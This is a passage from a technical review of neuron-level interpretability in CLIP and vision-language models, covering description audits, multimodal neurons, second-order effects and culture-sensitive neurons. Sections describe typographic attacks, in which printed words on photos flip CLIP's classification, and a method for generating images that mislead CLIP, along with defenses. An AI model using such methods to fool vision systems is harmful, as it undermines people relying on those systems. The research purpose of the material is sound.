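One reply to the audit is that researchers can treat automatic descriptions as leads to check rather than as facts. Huang and colleagues accept that OpenAI's descriptions can be useful for exploring hypotheses, provided that people who base decisions on them know the error rates. For example, a researcher could search 307,200 descriptions for neurons related to dates, shortlist 50 and test each one on 20 sentences. Those 1,000 sentences would expose most of the false leads.

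Checking the descriptions of shortlisted neurons would not recover neurons that the search missed. If a neuron responds to dates but its description mentions only punctuation, a search for date neurons will not shortlist it. Checking therefore makes descriptions safer to use for finding some examples of a kind of neuron, but not for claiming to have found all of them or concluding that a model has none.

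Another reply is that explainers have improved since 2023. Transluce's best-of-25 descriptions are an example, but the evidence for them is mainly their high simulation scores, which the neurons in the audit also had. Transluce scored its descriptions mostly on top-activating excerpts, which makes it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad, so choosing the best of 25 could even favour broad ones. Most of Transluce's descriptions also passed the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but a description that covered only half of what activates a neuron could easily pass that test. Testing a few hundred of Transluce's descriptions with Huang and colleagues' two sets of sentences would show directly whether precision and recall have improved.

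A better explainer also helps only to a limited extent when a neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron responds to weekdays, website names and a third, unrelated pattern, a short description of any one of them will have low recall. Listing all three would raise recall, but any wrong addition would lower precision.

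## Neurons in CLIP and other contrastive image-text models

Researchers can study CLIP's neurons with methods used for both image classifiers and language models. CLIP's image encoder takes only images, so they can search for a neuron's exemplars as they would in a classifier. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space, they can also compare what a neuron adds to the output with the vector for any word or phrase. This is similar to vocabulary projection, but it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect uses the shared space to label neurons in other networks, but the space is just as useful for describing CLIP's own neurons.

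### Photographs, drawings and written words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the ResNet image encoder in four CLIP models. For each neuron, they looked at dataset exemplars, images synthesised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures.

Neuron 244 in one model responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of the subject's name. By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, showed no significant response to drawings of faces or to text. Text reaches multimodal neurons only as part of an image, not as tokens, so they have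 in effect learned to recognise printed words. They are separate from the neurons of the text encoder.

Synthesised images are hard to interpret when a neuron responds to such different things. The optimisation tends to draw several of them at once, which produces nonsense, or to draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text, by maximising

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

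Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in a lower layer for image $x$, and $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them. The weights $w$ come from a linear probe that separates pictures of the theme from ordinary photographs. The product $g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each lower unit contributes to the neuron's activation, so the second term is larger for images in which units associated with the theme contribute most of that activation. For emotion neurons, the face theme produced matching expressions, such as a smile or wide eyes. Since the researcher chooses the theme, a face in the image is not evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to faces than to other things.

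The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, and 6% had no pattern they could name. The researchers did the judging themselves, and they reported only an impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. A blind comparison would have been valuable, because annotators studying BERT found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons.

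Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to oddly related subjects. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which are spelled similarly but have little else in common. Goh and colleagues suggest that such concepts may overlap in one form and then extend to others, but they have not ruled out coincidence.

### Measuring selectivity

The same study also examined images other than those that activated a neuron most strongly. The researchers divided the neuron's activation range into equal intervals, took the same number of images from each, and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data.

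Researchers labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person they found a neuron for in every CLIP model. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to him. People he had worked closely with, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations. Photographs of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags produced negative values. The researchers measured activations before the network's nonlinear function, which sets negative values to zero, so later parts of the network don't receive them.

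This method shows how many strongly activating images fit the label, but not how many images that fit the label activate the neuron strongly. Suppose the top interval contains 100 images, 95 of them related to Trump, while the interval around zero contains ten million, of which 0.01% are related to him. The lower interval then has about ten times as many related images, but a sample of 50 from it would probably include none. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As a partial check, they searched the web for pictures of various people giving speeches, and the neuron again activated most strongly for Trump.

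A neuron for East Africa shows why medium-strength activations matter. Its strongest activations were mainly on flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A description based only on the strongest activations would have left out the response to ethnicity.

Another neuron responds to pictures of words such as "terrorism" and "attack", and to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check that the association was not limited to this neuron, the researchers compared the whole layer's activations for different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest they observed for any word that doesn't contain "terror".

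### Written labels that change the answer

If the same neurons respond to an object and to its name, writing a name on a picture might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a text eight times at fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% or 8% of the pixels. They classified the pictures with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations. The classifier was 74.2% accurate without the added text.

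| Printed text | Target class | Pictures reclassified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Researchers call these typographic attacks. The printed text causes the errors, since nothing else in the picture changed. As with Mu and Andreas's altered sentences, it is less clear how much of the effect passes through the neurons. The best evidence that the neurons are involved is that the researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words. For example, the neuron for piggy banks also responds to "price" and "cheap". Ablating that neuron would have been a stronger test.

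They did intervene on single neurons in another experiment. They first estimated which neurons contribute to captions such as "I feel jealous", treating the match between image and caption as approximately linear in the neurons' activations. For that caption, they found a neuron for success and one for grumpiness. They then ran the encoder on a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each caption, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased. This is evidence that they estimated the direction of these neurons' effects correctly, although a blank image is an unusual input.

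In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied the conflict between written words and visual content with a much larger labelled query set. Their images show colour names printed in other colours, such as "red" in blue letters. When the query was about the colour of the letters on a white background, CLIP's answer matched the printed word in 81.1% of cases and the correct colour in 16.7%.

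To classify each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and calculated what share of their total activation came from images with a given colour label. If the top three images have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and only the first two contain the word "red", the share for that word is 9/10. No word appeared in its own colour, so a neuron couldn't score highly for the word "red" just by responding to red letters.

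Neurons for particular colour words became more common in deeper layers. Neurons that responded to a colour as a word, as a letter colour and as a background appeared in shallower layers. Multimodal neurons are therefore not limited to deep layers. Goh and colleagues first found them there, but had examined only the last convolutional layer. The result may not extend to people or places, because colour is a simple property.

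Recent work on typographic attacks has focused on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. *Dyslexify* (2025) changed how much attention certain heads gave to image patches, and found that more attention made CLIP more likely to choose the printed label, while less made it more likely to choose the object. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also looks for the heads responsible, and argues that the search in *Dyslexify* becomes less reliable in deeper models. A neuron that responds to printed words may therefore be only one part of how those words affect CLIP's answer.

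### Following a neuron through later attention

The causal evidence for single neurons in the ResNet models came from the last layer. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied feed-forward neurons in the middle and later layers of CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. This encoder has one vector for each image patch and an extra vector called the class token. Attention copies information from the patches to the class token, and a final matrix $P$ converts the class token into CLIP's output.

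A neuron directly affects the output only through what it adds to the class token. Earlier work found that the direct contributions of whole feed-forward layers are almost the same for every image, so these contributions can't explain how CLIP tells images apart. Ablation has a different problem, because many neurons carry overlapping information and later layers can compensate when one is removed.

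Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated the second-order effect, which is what a neuron contributes through all later attention heads. For a neuron with output weights $w$, they compute

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i(I)\;P\,W^{l',h}w$$

The sums run over later layers $l'$, heads $h$ and positions $i$ in image $I$. The neuron's activation at position $i$ is $p_i$, the class token's attention to that position is $a_i^{l',h}$, and $W^{l',h}$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies.

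Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and two heads read from that patch. Multiplying the neuron's weights by each head's matrix and by $P$ gives (1, 0) for the first head and (0, 1) for the second. If the heads' attention to the patch is 0.5 and 0.1, the neuron's effect is 4 × 0.5 × (1, 0) + 4 × 0.1 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.4). If the two attention values were swapped in another image, the effect would be (0.4, 2). The same neuron could therefore push the output in quite different directions on different images.

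In practice, a single direction $r$ worked well for each neuron:

$$\phi(I) \approx x(I)\,r + b$$

where $x(I)$ is a number that depends on the image and $b$ is the average effect. They found $r$ by taking the images with the largest effects, out of about 5,000, and computing the main direction along which those effects vary. Replacing every effect in a layer with this approximation barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. In layer 9, however, the main direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance, so accuracy is a fairly forgiving test. For the effects measured by ablation, the figure was 11.0%.

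Layers 8 to 10 of the 12-layer model had the largest second-order effects. When the researchers replaced these effects in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the activations with their averages and let later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the difference to later layers compensating. The 52.3% figure is therefore the better guide to how much the model depends on layer 9, while the 29.6% figure reflects how much the layer normally contributes through attention.

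Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. On the other images, replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy, but doing so on only the 100 images with the largest effects significantly reduced accuracy. In a larger model, the effects were spread over more layers but had the same properties.

### Writing the effect as a sum of words

The direction $r$ lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so the next step was to approximate it with a weighted sum of text vectors:

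$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is the text encoder's vector for text $t_j$, and most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the text that best fits whatever the sum does not yet explain, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until it has the chosen number of texts. Gandelsman and colleagues tried the 30,000 most common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For two neurons in layer 9, the four leading texts from each pool, shortened here, were:

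| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; extreme weather; a bucket on a construction site (negative weight); a holiday service |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a celebrity endorsing a brand; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

They cite neuron 2914 as polysemantic because its effect is large for both boats and cars. Luxury could also be a common theme, although motorhomes and neck folds don't fit it.

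Accuracy approached that of the original model when the sum for each neuron had 128 words. A sum of four words is easy to read but gives a much worse approximation, and 128 words are too many to be a practical description. With 30,000 words to choose from, a sum of 128 can probably approximate even a meaningless direction fairly well, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the words describe the neuron, and the applications are a better test.

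### Misleading images and segmentation

If a neuron's effect points towards both "elephant" and "dog", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP more likely to answer "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to generate misleading images:

1. Take the difference between the text vectors for the wrong class and the right one.
2. Find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with this difference.
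3. Pick the 25 words with the highest total weight in those neurons' descriptions, counting each neuron by how well it aligns.
4. Have a language model write scenes that contain the right class and objects from the list but not the wrong class, and have an image generator draw them.

They removed faulty pictures by hand and counted how many out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. The comparisons were words from random neurons, words from effects measured by ablation, and the words whose vectors were closest to the difference in step 1.

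| Picture shows | CLIP answers | Second-order effects | Ablation effects | Closest words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The second-order method did best on all five tasks, and the results with random neurons rule out the explanation that any crowded scene confuses CLIP. But most success rates are low, and some of the method's leads over the alternatives are uncertain. For birds and frogs, the standard deviations were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for the closest words.

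The second application was segmentation, or marking the pixels that belong to an object. For each class name, the researchers chose the 200 neurons whose directions aligned most strongly with it, averaged their activations at each image patch and applied a threshold. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested. Intersection over union was 59.0, compared with 58.1 for the earlier method.

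The gains are small, but the result is useful for judging the descriptions. The method selects neurons by their effect on the output, while the segmentation depends on where they activate. A good segmentation therefore means that neurons pushing the output towards "dog" tend, as a group, to activate on the dog, though it doesn't establish this for any single neuron.

### When exemplars and effects disagree

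An individual neuron's exemplars and its second-order effect can suggest different descriptions. A neuron may activate strongly on a patch that the class token does not attend to, so its exemplars would suggest a clear subject even though its second-order effect is close to zero. The effect can also point towards a word for a concept that the neuron does not respond to, because several concepts have similar text vectors.

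The rates of polysemantic neurons are not comparable either. Goh and colleagues classed 18% of their sample as polysemantic, while Gandelsman and colleagues describe polysemanticity as a general property of the neurons they studied, which were in a different kind of network and mostly further from the output. Classing a neuron as polysemantic also takes judgement, because CLIP can group pictures by meaning as well as by appearance. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) recounts earlier work that found CLIP features for death and for music, which responded to images with no visual similarity.

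Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied the effect-based approach to the ResNet design in which multimodal neurons were first found. In the model they used, the output of the last convolutional layer goes into a final attention layer with 48 heads. Approximating each neuron's contribution with one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using one direction for each neuron-head pair kept it at 70.7%. The lack of a drop with neuron-head pairs follows from the calculation, because each head always multiplies a given neuron's activation by the same vector. The drop with one direction per neuron is more informative, because it shows that the same neuron's contribution differs noticeably between heads.

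Neuron 624 contributes most on images of butterflies, but through head 21 it contributes most on images of clothing with butterflies on it. The leading words for this neuron-head pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing. For neuron 2384, whose top images show routers, the words for one neuron-head pair begin with "routers", but the words for the whole neuron begin with "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", from which a reader would not have guessed its subject. Bu and Gandelsman found that many pairs remain polysemantic, so splitting a neuron by head helps only partly.

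Some neurons have a role that neither kind of description would identify. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues studied a quirk of image transformers, in which a few patch vectors become far larger than the rest and receive most of the class token's attention. These patches usually lie in plain areas, such as a uniform background, and their vectors hold information about the whole image instead of the patch's own content. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer appeared to cause this.

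When the researchers copied these neurons' highest activations to a randomly chosen patch and set them to zero elsewhere, the large vector moved to that patch. Setting the activations to zero everywhere lowered classification performance by about 20%, so the model's performance depends on these neurons even though they represent no particular object. Exemplars would misleadingly suggest that such a neuron detects plain backgrounds. The second-order calculation would also miss the neurons' main role, because it treats the attention weights as fixed and leaves out a neuron's influence on them.

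Moving the large vectors onto a patch also erases the local detail there. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend against typographic attacks. They moved the vectors onto the patches with printed text and report a 43% improvement in robustness.

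## Searching images and text together in generative vision-language models

A generative model such as LLaVA processes visual and text tokens with the same feed-forward neurons, so a researcher can record a neuron's response to both in one run. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues did this for all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023). The language model has 32 layers with 11,008 of these neurons in each.

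The query set consisted of 23,000 photographs with detailed written descriptions, all from LLaVA's training data. For each neuron, Xu and colleagues kept the 50 image-text pairs that produced the highest activations. They then rescaled the activations, setting negative values to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10. LLaVA-1.5's neurons are gated, and Xu and colleagues recorded only the gate's values, as Tang and colleagues did in their study of languages.

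### Sorting neurons by the tokens that activate them

The sorting rule first labels each of the neuron's 50 image-text pairs. A pair is visual-activated if more than four of its visual tokens have an activation above 2, and text-activated if more than two of its text tokens have an activation above 3. A pair that is only visual-activated is a visual sample, one that is only text-activated is a text sample, one that is both is multimodal, and one that is neither is unknown. The rule then uses the share of each type among the 50 pairs as the probability that the neuron itself is of that type.

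Suppose a neuron responds to bicycles, and four of its 50 pairs have these counts:

| Photograph | Visual tokens above 2 | Text tokens above 3 | Type of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle shop | 60 | 5 | Multimodal |
| Bicycle against a wall | 12 | 2 | Visual |
| Street with a distant cyclist | 3 | 4 | Text |
| Child wearing a helmet | 2 | 1 | Unknown |

If 33 of the 50 pairs are multimodal, 12 visual, 3 text and 2 unknown, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.04. The neuron is probably multimodal, but not clearly so. In the second pair, the neuron responded to both the picture and the word, but the pair counts as visual simply because the description mentions the bicycle twice instead of three times.

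Xu and colleagues repeated the search on InternVL 2.5 8B, a newer model with 458,752 neurons. The percentages of neurons with a probability above 80% for one type were:

| Type | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Text | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Multimodal | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Unknown | 5.7 | 12.8 |

In both models, only about 31% of neurons clearly belong to one type. The others, like the bicycle neuron, vary from one pair to the next.

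In both models, among the roughly 10,000 neurons with the highest probability for each type, visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models first process each kind of input separately and then combine them.

They attribute InternVL's larger share of visual neurons to its greater emphasis on visual data in training. The thresholds may also contribute, because they count tokens and the two models divide their input differently. LLaVA-1.5's tokenizer splits "doughnuts" into four tokens, so a single mention can make a pair text-activated if the neuron responds to all four, whereas "tie" is one token and must appear three times. InternVL's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and should split fewer words, which would make text-activated pairs rarer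 even if the neurons behaved the same way. The models also produce different numbers of visual tokens for the same picture, so a threshold of "more than four" visual tokens is not equally strict for both.

The rule also does not check whether a neuron responds to the same concept in pictures and in text. A neuron that activates on lamps in photographs and on the first word of every sentence would count as multimodal. The rule is therefore looser than Goh and colleagues' definition, which requires a common subject. In the examples Xu and colleagues inspected, the subjects usually matched. One neuron responded to ties in both pictures and text, and another responded to zebras in a picture and to words such as "walking" and "standing". But one of their multimodal neurons responded to both doughnuts and carrots. They class it as polysemantic, though it might instead respond to food in general.

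### What the unknown neurons do

Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as having low activations on both kinds of token, and suggest that some may be redundant. But their rule also classes a neuron as unknown if it responds very strongly to only a few tokens. For example, a token detector whose activation reaches 10 on one word in each description and that stays inactive elsewhere would be classed as unknown in every pair.

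They tested whether the model needs these neurons by removing the ones most likely to be unknown and, for comparison, equal numbers of random neurons. LLaVA then answered 1,000 questions about photographs from COCO, the collection that supplied the query set, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of neurons removed | Unknown neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
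| None | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.4% | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 10.2% | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

Unknown neurons matter less than random ones, but removing 6.4% of the network still lowered performance by more than 4 points, so the unknown neurons are not all redundant. The test also can't detect neurons that the model needs for other material. A neuron for French grammar or X-rays would be inactive on almost every COCO photograph and its English description, so it would look unknown and unnecessary.

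The narrow query set affects the text side in particular. The descriptions are formulaic, and most of the examples Xu and colleagues print begin with "The image features". One of their text neurons activates on the first word of each sentence. It may do the same in novels and legal contracts, or it may respond to something specific to these descriptions.

Another difficulty is that each description matches its photograph. LLaVA reads the visual tokens first, so the description can't affect the activations on them, but attention lets the picture affect the activation on every word. A neuron that activates on the word "doughnuts" might stay inactive if the picture showed a bicycle. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) found neurons like this by comparing activations on words for things in the picture with activations on words for things absent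 from it. Each neuron's score is one minus the overlap between the two distributions of activations. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons made the model worse at recognising that something was absent. Pairing some descriptions with the wrong photographs would show how many of Xu and colleagues' multimodal neurons respond to a word regardless of the picture.

### Simulating activations on a picture

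Xu and colleagues described the neurons by adapting OpenAI's procedure for GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4o as the explainer. They gave GPT-4o five image-text pairs, with the text as a list of tokens and activations. They could not list the visual tokens the same way because GPT-4o divides pictures into its own tokens, which don't correspond to LLaVA's. They tried converting each picture into codes from an image-compression network, but GPT-4o would have needed far more examples than the prompt could hold to learn what the codes meant.

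They solved this by covering each photograph with a layer that was more transparent where the neuron was more active. This improved the descriptions. Given five unaltered photographs of rooms, GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "indoor settings or rooms", but when the layer highlighted the active patches, it described the neuron as responding to lamps.

The simulator has a harder task because it must give every patch its own value, which requires identifying exactly which patches the lamp covers. GPT-4o could recognise a lamp but couldn't reliably locate it, and Xu and colleagues' attempt to use it as the visual simulator failed. They replaced it with Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation model that marks the pixels in a picture that match a given phrase. Patches inside the marked area receive a simulated activation of 1, and all others receive 0. GPT-4o still simulated the activations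 on text.

The simulation score covers only visual tokens for visual neurons and only text tokens for text neurons. For multimodal neurons, it is the average of two separate correlations. Xu and colleagues scored 800 neurons of each type, chosen from those that clearly belonged to that type. They gave the explainer either five of a neuron's top 20 pairs or five random pairs from the whole query set. In both cases, they tested on five other pairs from the top 20.

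| Type | LLaVA-1.5, top pairs | LLaVA-1.5, random pairs | InternVL 2.5, top pairs | InternVL 2.5, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These averages are low, especially given that the neurons were chosen because their type was clear. Exemplars raised scores considerably for text neurons but by only 0.02 for visual neurons in both models. The descriptions of visual neurons may be poor, or the simulator may be too crude to score better descriptions higher.

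Scoring a description with a mask is crude because the mask gives every patch of the object the same value. Suppose a picture has ten patches, four of which show a lamp, and a lamp neuron has activations of 10, 6, 2 and 2 on those four and 0 elsewhere. Even with the correct description and a perfect mask, the score is only 0.76. If the neuron activates on just one of the lamp's patches, the same mask scores 0.41. A neuron that responds to an object's edge or to one of its parts will therefore score badly even when the description names the right object. Descriptions of actions or relations, such as "people holding or interacting with objects", are also hard to turn into a mask.

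The scores for visual and text neurons come from different simulators with different weaknesses, so the lower scores of visual neurons don't show that they are harder to describe. We can learn much about the descriptions only from comparisons within a row, where the simulator is the same.

The printed examples are much better than average. Neuron 8997 in layer 2, described as responding to "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together", scored 0.66 and 0.62 on two photographs. Neuron 4347 in layer 16, described as responding to "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways", scored 0.60 and 0.51, although it is a visual neuron that barely responds to words. The score leaves out the text tokens, so it can't show this mistake. The test pairs are also among those that activate the neuron most strongly, so, as in the tests on language models, the scores would rarely show that a description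 is too broad.

### Visual domains

Other studies start with labelled sets of inputs and look for neurons that respond differently across them, as Tang and colleagues did with languages. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses five visual domains as labels: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving, and satellite or aerial photographs. It selects 1% of neurons with Tang and colleagues' entropy rule and assigns each to every domain where its activation probability exceeds a threshold.

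Huo and colleagues searched the image encoder, connecting network and language model of InstructBLIP (2023) and LLaVA-NeXT (early 2024). In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, 2,120 neurons counted as specific to satellite and aerial photographs, 1,536 to driving, 915 to medical images, 683 to everyday scenes and 423 to documents. These counts total 5,677, but 1% of the language model's neurons is only about 3,500, so many of the "domain-specific" neurons belong to more than one domain.

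They then ablated each domain's neurons in all parts of the model and tested it on questions from that domain. The results are percentages on each dataset's own measure:

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT, before | LLaVA-NeXT, after | InstructBLIP, before | InstructBLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 18.0 |
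| Satellite and aerial | 42.5 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

Removing each domain's neurons raised four of the ten scores, and the largest drop was 4.0 points, about 9% of the original score. The comparisons have no matching control with random neurons, so they can't show that these neurons matter more than others. They also test each domain's neurons only on that domain, so they can't show that removing them leaves other domains unharmed.

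A second test, which did include random neurons, measured how far ablation shifted the model's final internal vectors. Ablating domain-specific neurons shifted them between 1.5 and 3 times as much as ablating random ones. Since a large internal shift had little effect on the answers, Huo and colleagues conclude that the models contain domain-specific information but don't fully use it. In LLaVA-NeXT, however, almost all of this shift came from neurons in the image encoder. Ablating the selected neurons in the language model shifted its final vectors by at most 0.1%. A simpler explanation for the language model's result is that the entropy rule selected neurons with little influence, as it seems to have done in some of the tests on languages.

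### Modalities

One sample contains both images and text, so labels for whole samples can't be used to compare the two. *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) therefore labelled each token by its modality. For Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, the types were text, image, video and the special markers that separate them. For Qwen2-Audio, the input was text and sound.

MINER scores each neuron separately on each type of token, using one of five possible measures: how often the neuron is active, its average activation, its maximum activation, and two averages that weight tokens by attention. The choice of measure can change which neurons rank highest. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on 90 out of 100 image tokens, another has an activation of 8 on five of them, and both are at 0 elsewhere. The first neuron ranks higher by frequency (0.90 against 0.05), but the second ranks higher by average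 activation (0.40 against 0.09) and by maximum (8 against 0.1).

The method then adds up each neuron's scores over many samples and selects the neurons with the highest totals. It can select equal numbers of neurons from every layer and modality, relax either condition, or ignore both. By default, the mask includes the neurons selected for all modalities.

Ablating 2% of neurons in this way lowered Qwen2-VL's average score over four benchmarks from 0.56 to 0.24, and Qwen2-Audio's average over three from 0.69 to 0.31. In a separate comparison, ablating a random 2% had almost no effect. Some small sets of neurons are therefore much more important than others, but these two drops are the largest among many sets tested. Huang and colleagues chose Qwen2-VL's neurons with 15 different combinations of datasets, and the average score after ablation ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.41.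 When they chose neurons with all four datasets, the score was 0.46.

The scoring rule mattered even more. In one test, ablating random neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, and ablating neurons chosen by activation frequency reduced it only to 0.88 or 0.89. Ablating neurons chosen by combining the average and the maximum, with no restriction on layers or modalities, reduced it to 0.17. No other combination of measure and selection rule brought it below 0.66, and ablating neurons chosen by weighting all five measures equally had little or no effect.

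It is also doubtful that these neurons are specific to a modality. MINER selects neurons that score highly on image tokens, for example, without subtracting their scores on text tokens. A neuron with extreme activations on every token would be selected for all modalities, and ablating it might break the model generally. The results for Qwen2-Audio suggest this, because its accuracy on MMLU, a written test with four options per question, fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. Guessing would score about 0.25, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

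Huang and colleagues varied which modalities' neurons they ablated, and found that captions became worse as they included more modalities. But including more modalities normally means ablating more neurons, which could explain the result by itself. A better test would be to ablate only the neurons for images and check whether answers to text-only questions stay the same.

The modality-specific neurons identified by MINER were mostly in the early layers, with a few in the last ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model combines the modalities early. Xu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, because their multimodal neurons were mostly in the late layers. Their visual and text neurons were also common in early layers, so the locations found in the two studies don't conflict. The studies disagree about how to interpret a layer with many modality-specific neurons.

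### Cultures

The best-controlled of these comparisons is *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2026). It used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries. One question shows an Indian sweet called tilgul and asks at which festival people usually eat it. CVQA labels each question with a country and a language, and the study combined some of these labels to define 25 "cultures". It used English translations of all the questions so that the search would not simply find neurons for languages.

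For each neuron, they measured the share of visual and text tokens on which its gate was positive, using only questions that the model answered correctly. Their selection rule, ConAct, assigns a neuron to the culture with the highest activation probability, $P^{(1)}$, and scores it by the distance to the runner-up:

$$s = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

ConAct differs from the entropy rule when two cultures are similar. Suppose one neuron is active on 40% of tokens for Japan, 38% for South Korea and 5% for every other culture. A second is active on 50% for Japan and 40% for every other culture. The first neuron has the lower entropy, but its ConAct score is only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the second. ConAct therefore finds neurons that distinguish one culture from all others, even if they are active on much other material. So Zhao and colleagues call the neurons culture-sensitive and don't claim they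 are dedicated to one culture.

They found the neurons with half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For each culture they ablated 1% of the language model's neurons, then measured accuracy on that culture and on the others. If the neurons are specific, accuracy should fall much more for their own culture. They ran this test on three models, comparing ConAct with random neurons, an entropy rule and a rule that picks the neurons whose activation probability for a culture is furthest from their average over all cultures. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

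| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-VL, own culture | Qwen2.5-VL, others | Pangea, own culture | Pangea, others | LLaVA-v1.6, own culture | LLaVA-v1.6, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.19 | – | +1.02 | – | −0.50 | – |
| Entropy rule | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Distance from average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

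The random neurons were the same for every culture, so each model has only one figure for them. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, ConAct's neurons affected their own culture much more than others. In LLaVA-v1.6, the difference was below 1 point, and the rule based on distance from the average did slightly better. The entropy rule's neurons had almost no culture-specific effect in any model. In LLaVA-v1.6, they did as much damage to other cultures as to their own, so testing only one culture would have made them look culture-specific.

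The effect is less consistent for finer categories. When Zhao and colleagues separated India's questions by language, ablating the neurons for Marathi raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4 points, or only about four of the 101 test questions. Among Spanish-speaking countries, ablating the neurons for Mexico lowered accuracy on Mexican questions by 6.8 points, but ablating the neurons for one country often changed 8% to 12% of the answers about another.

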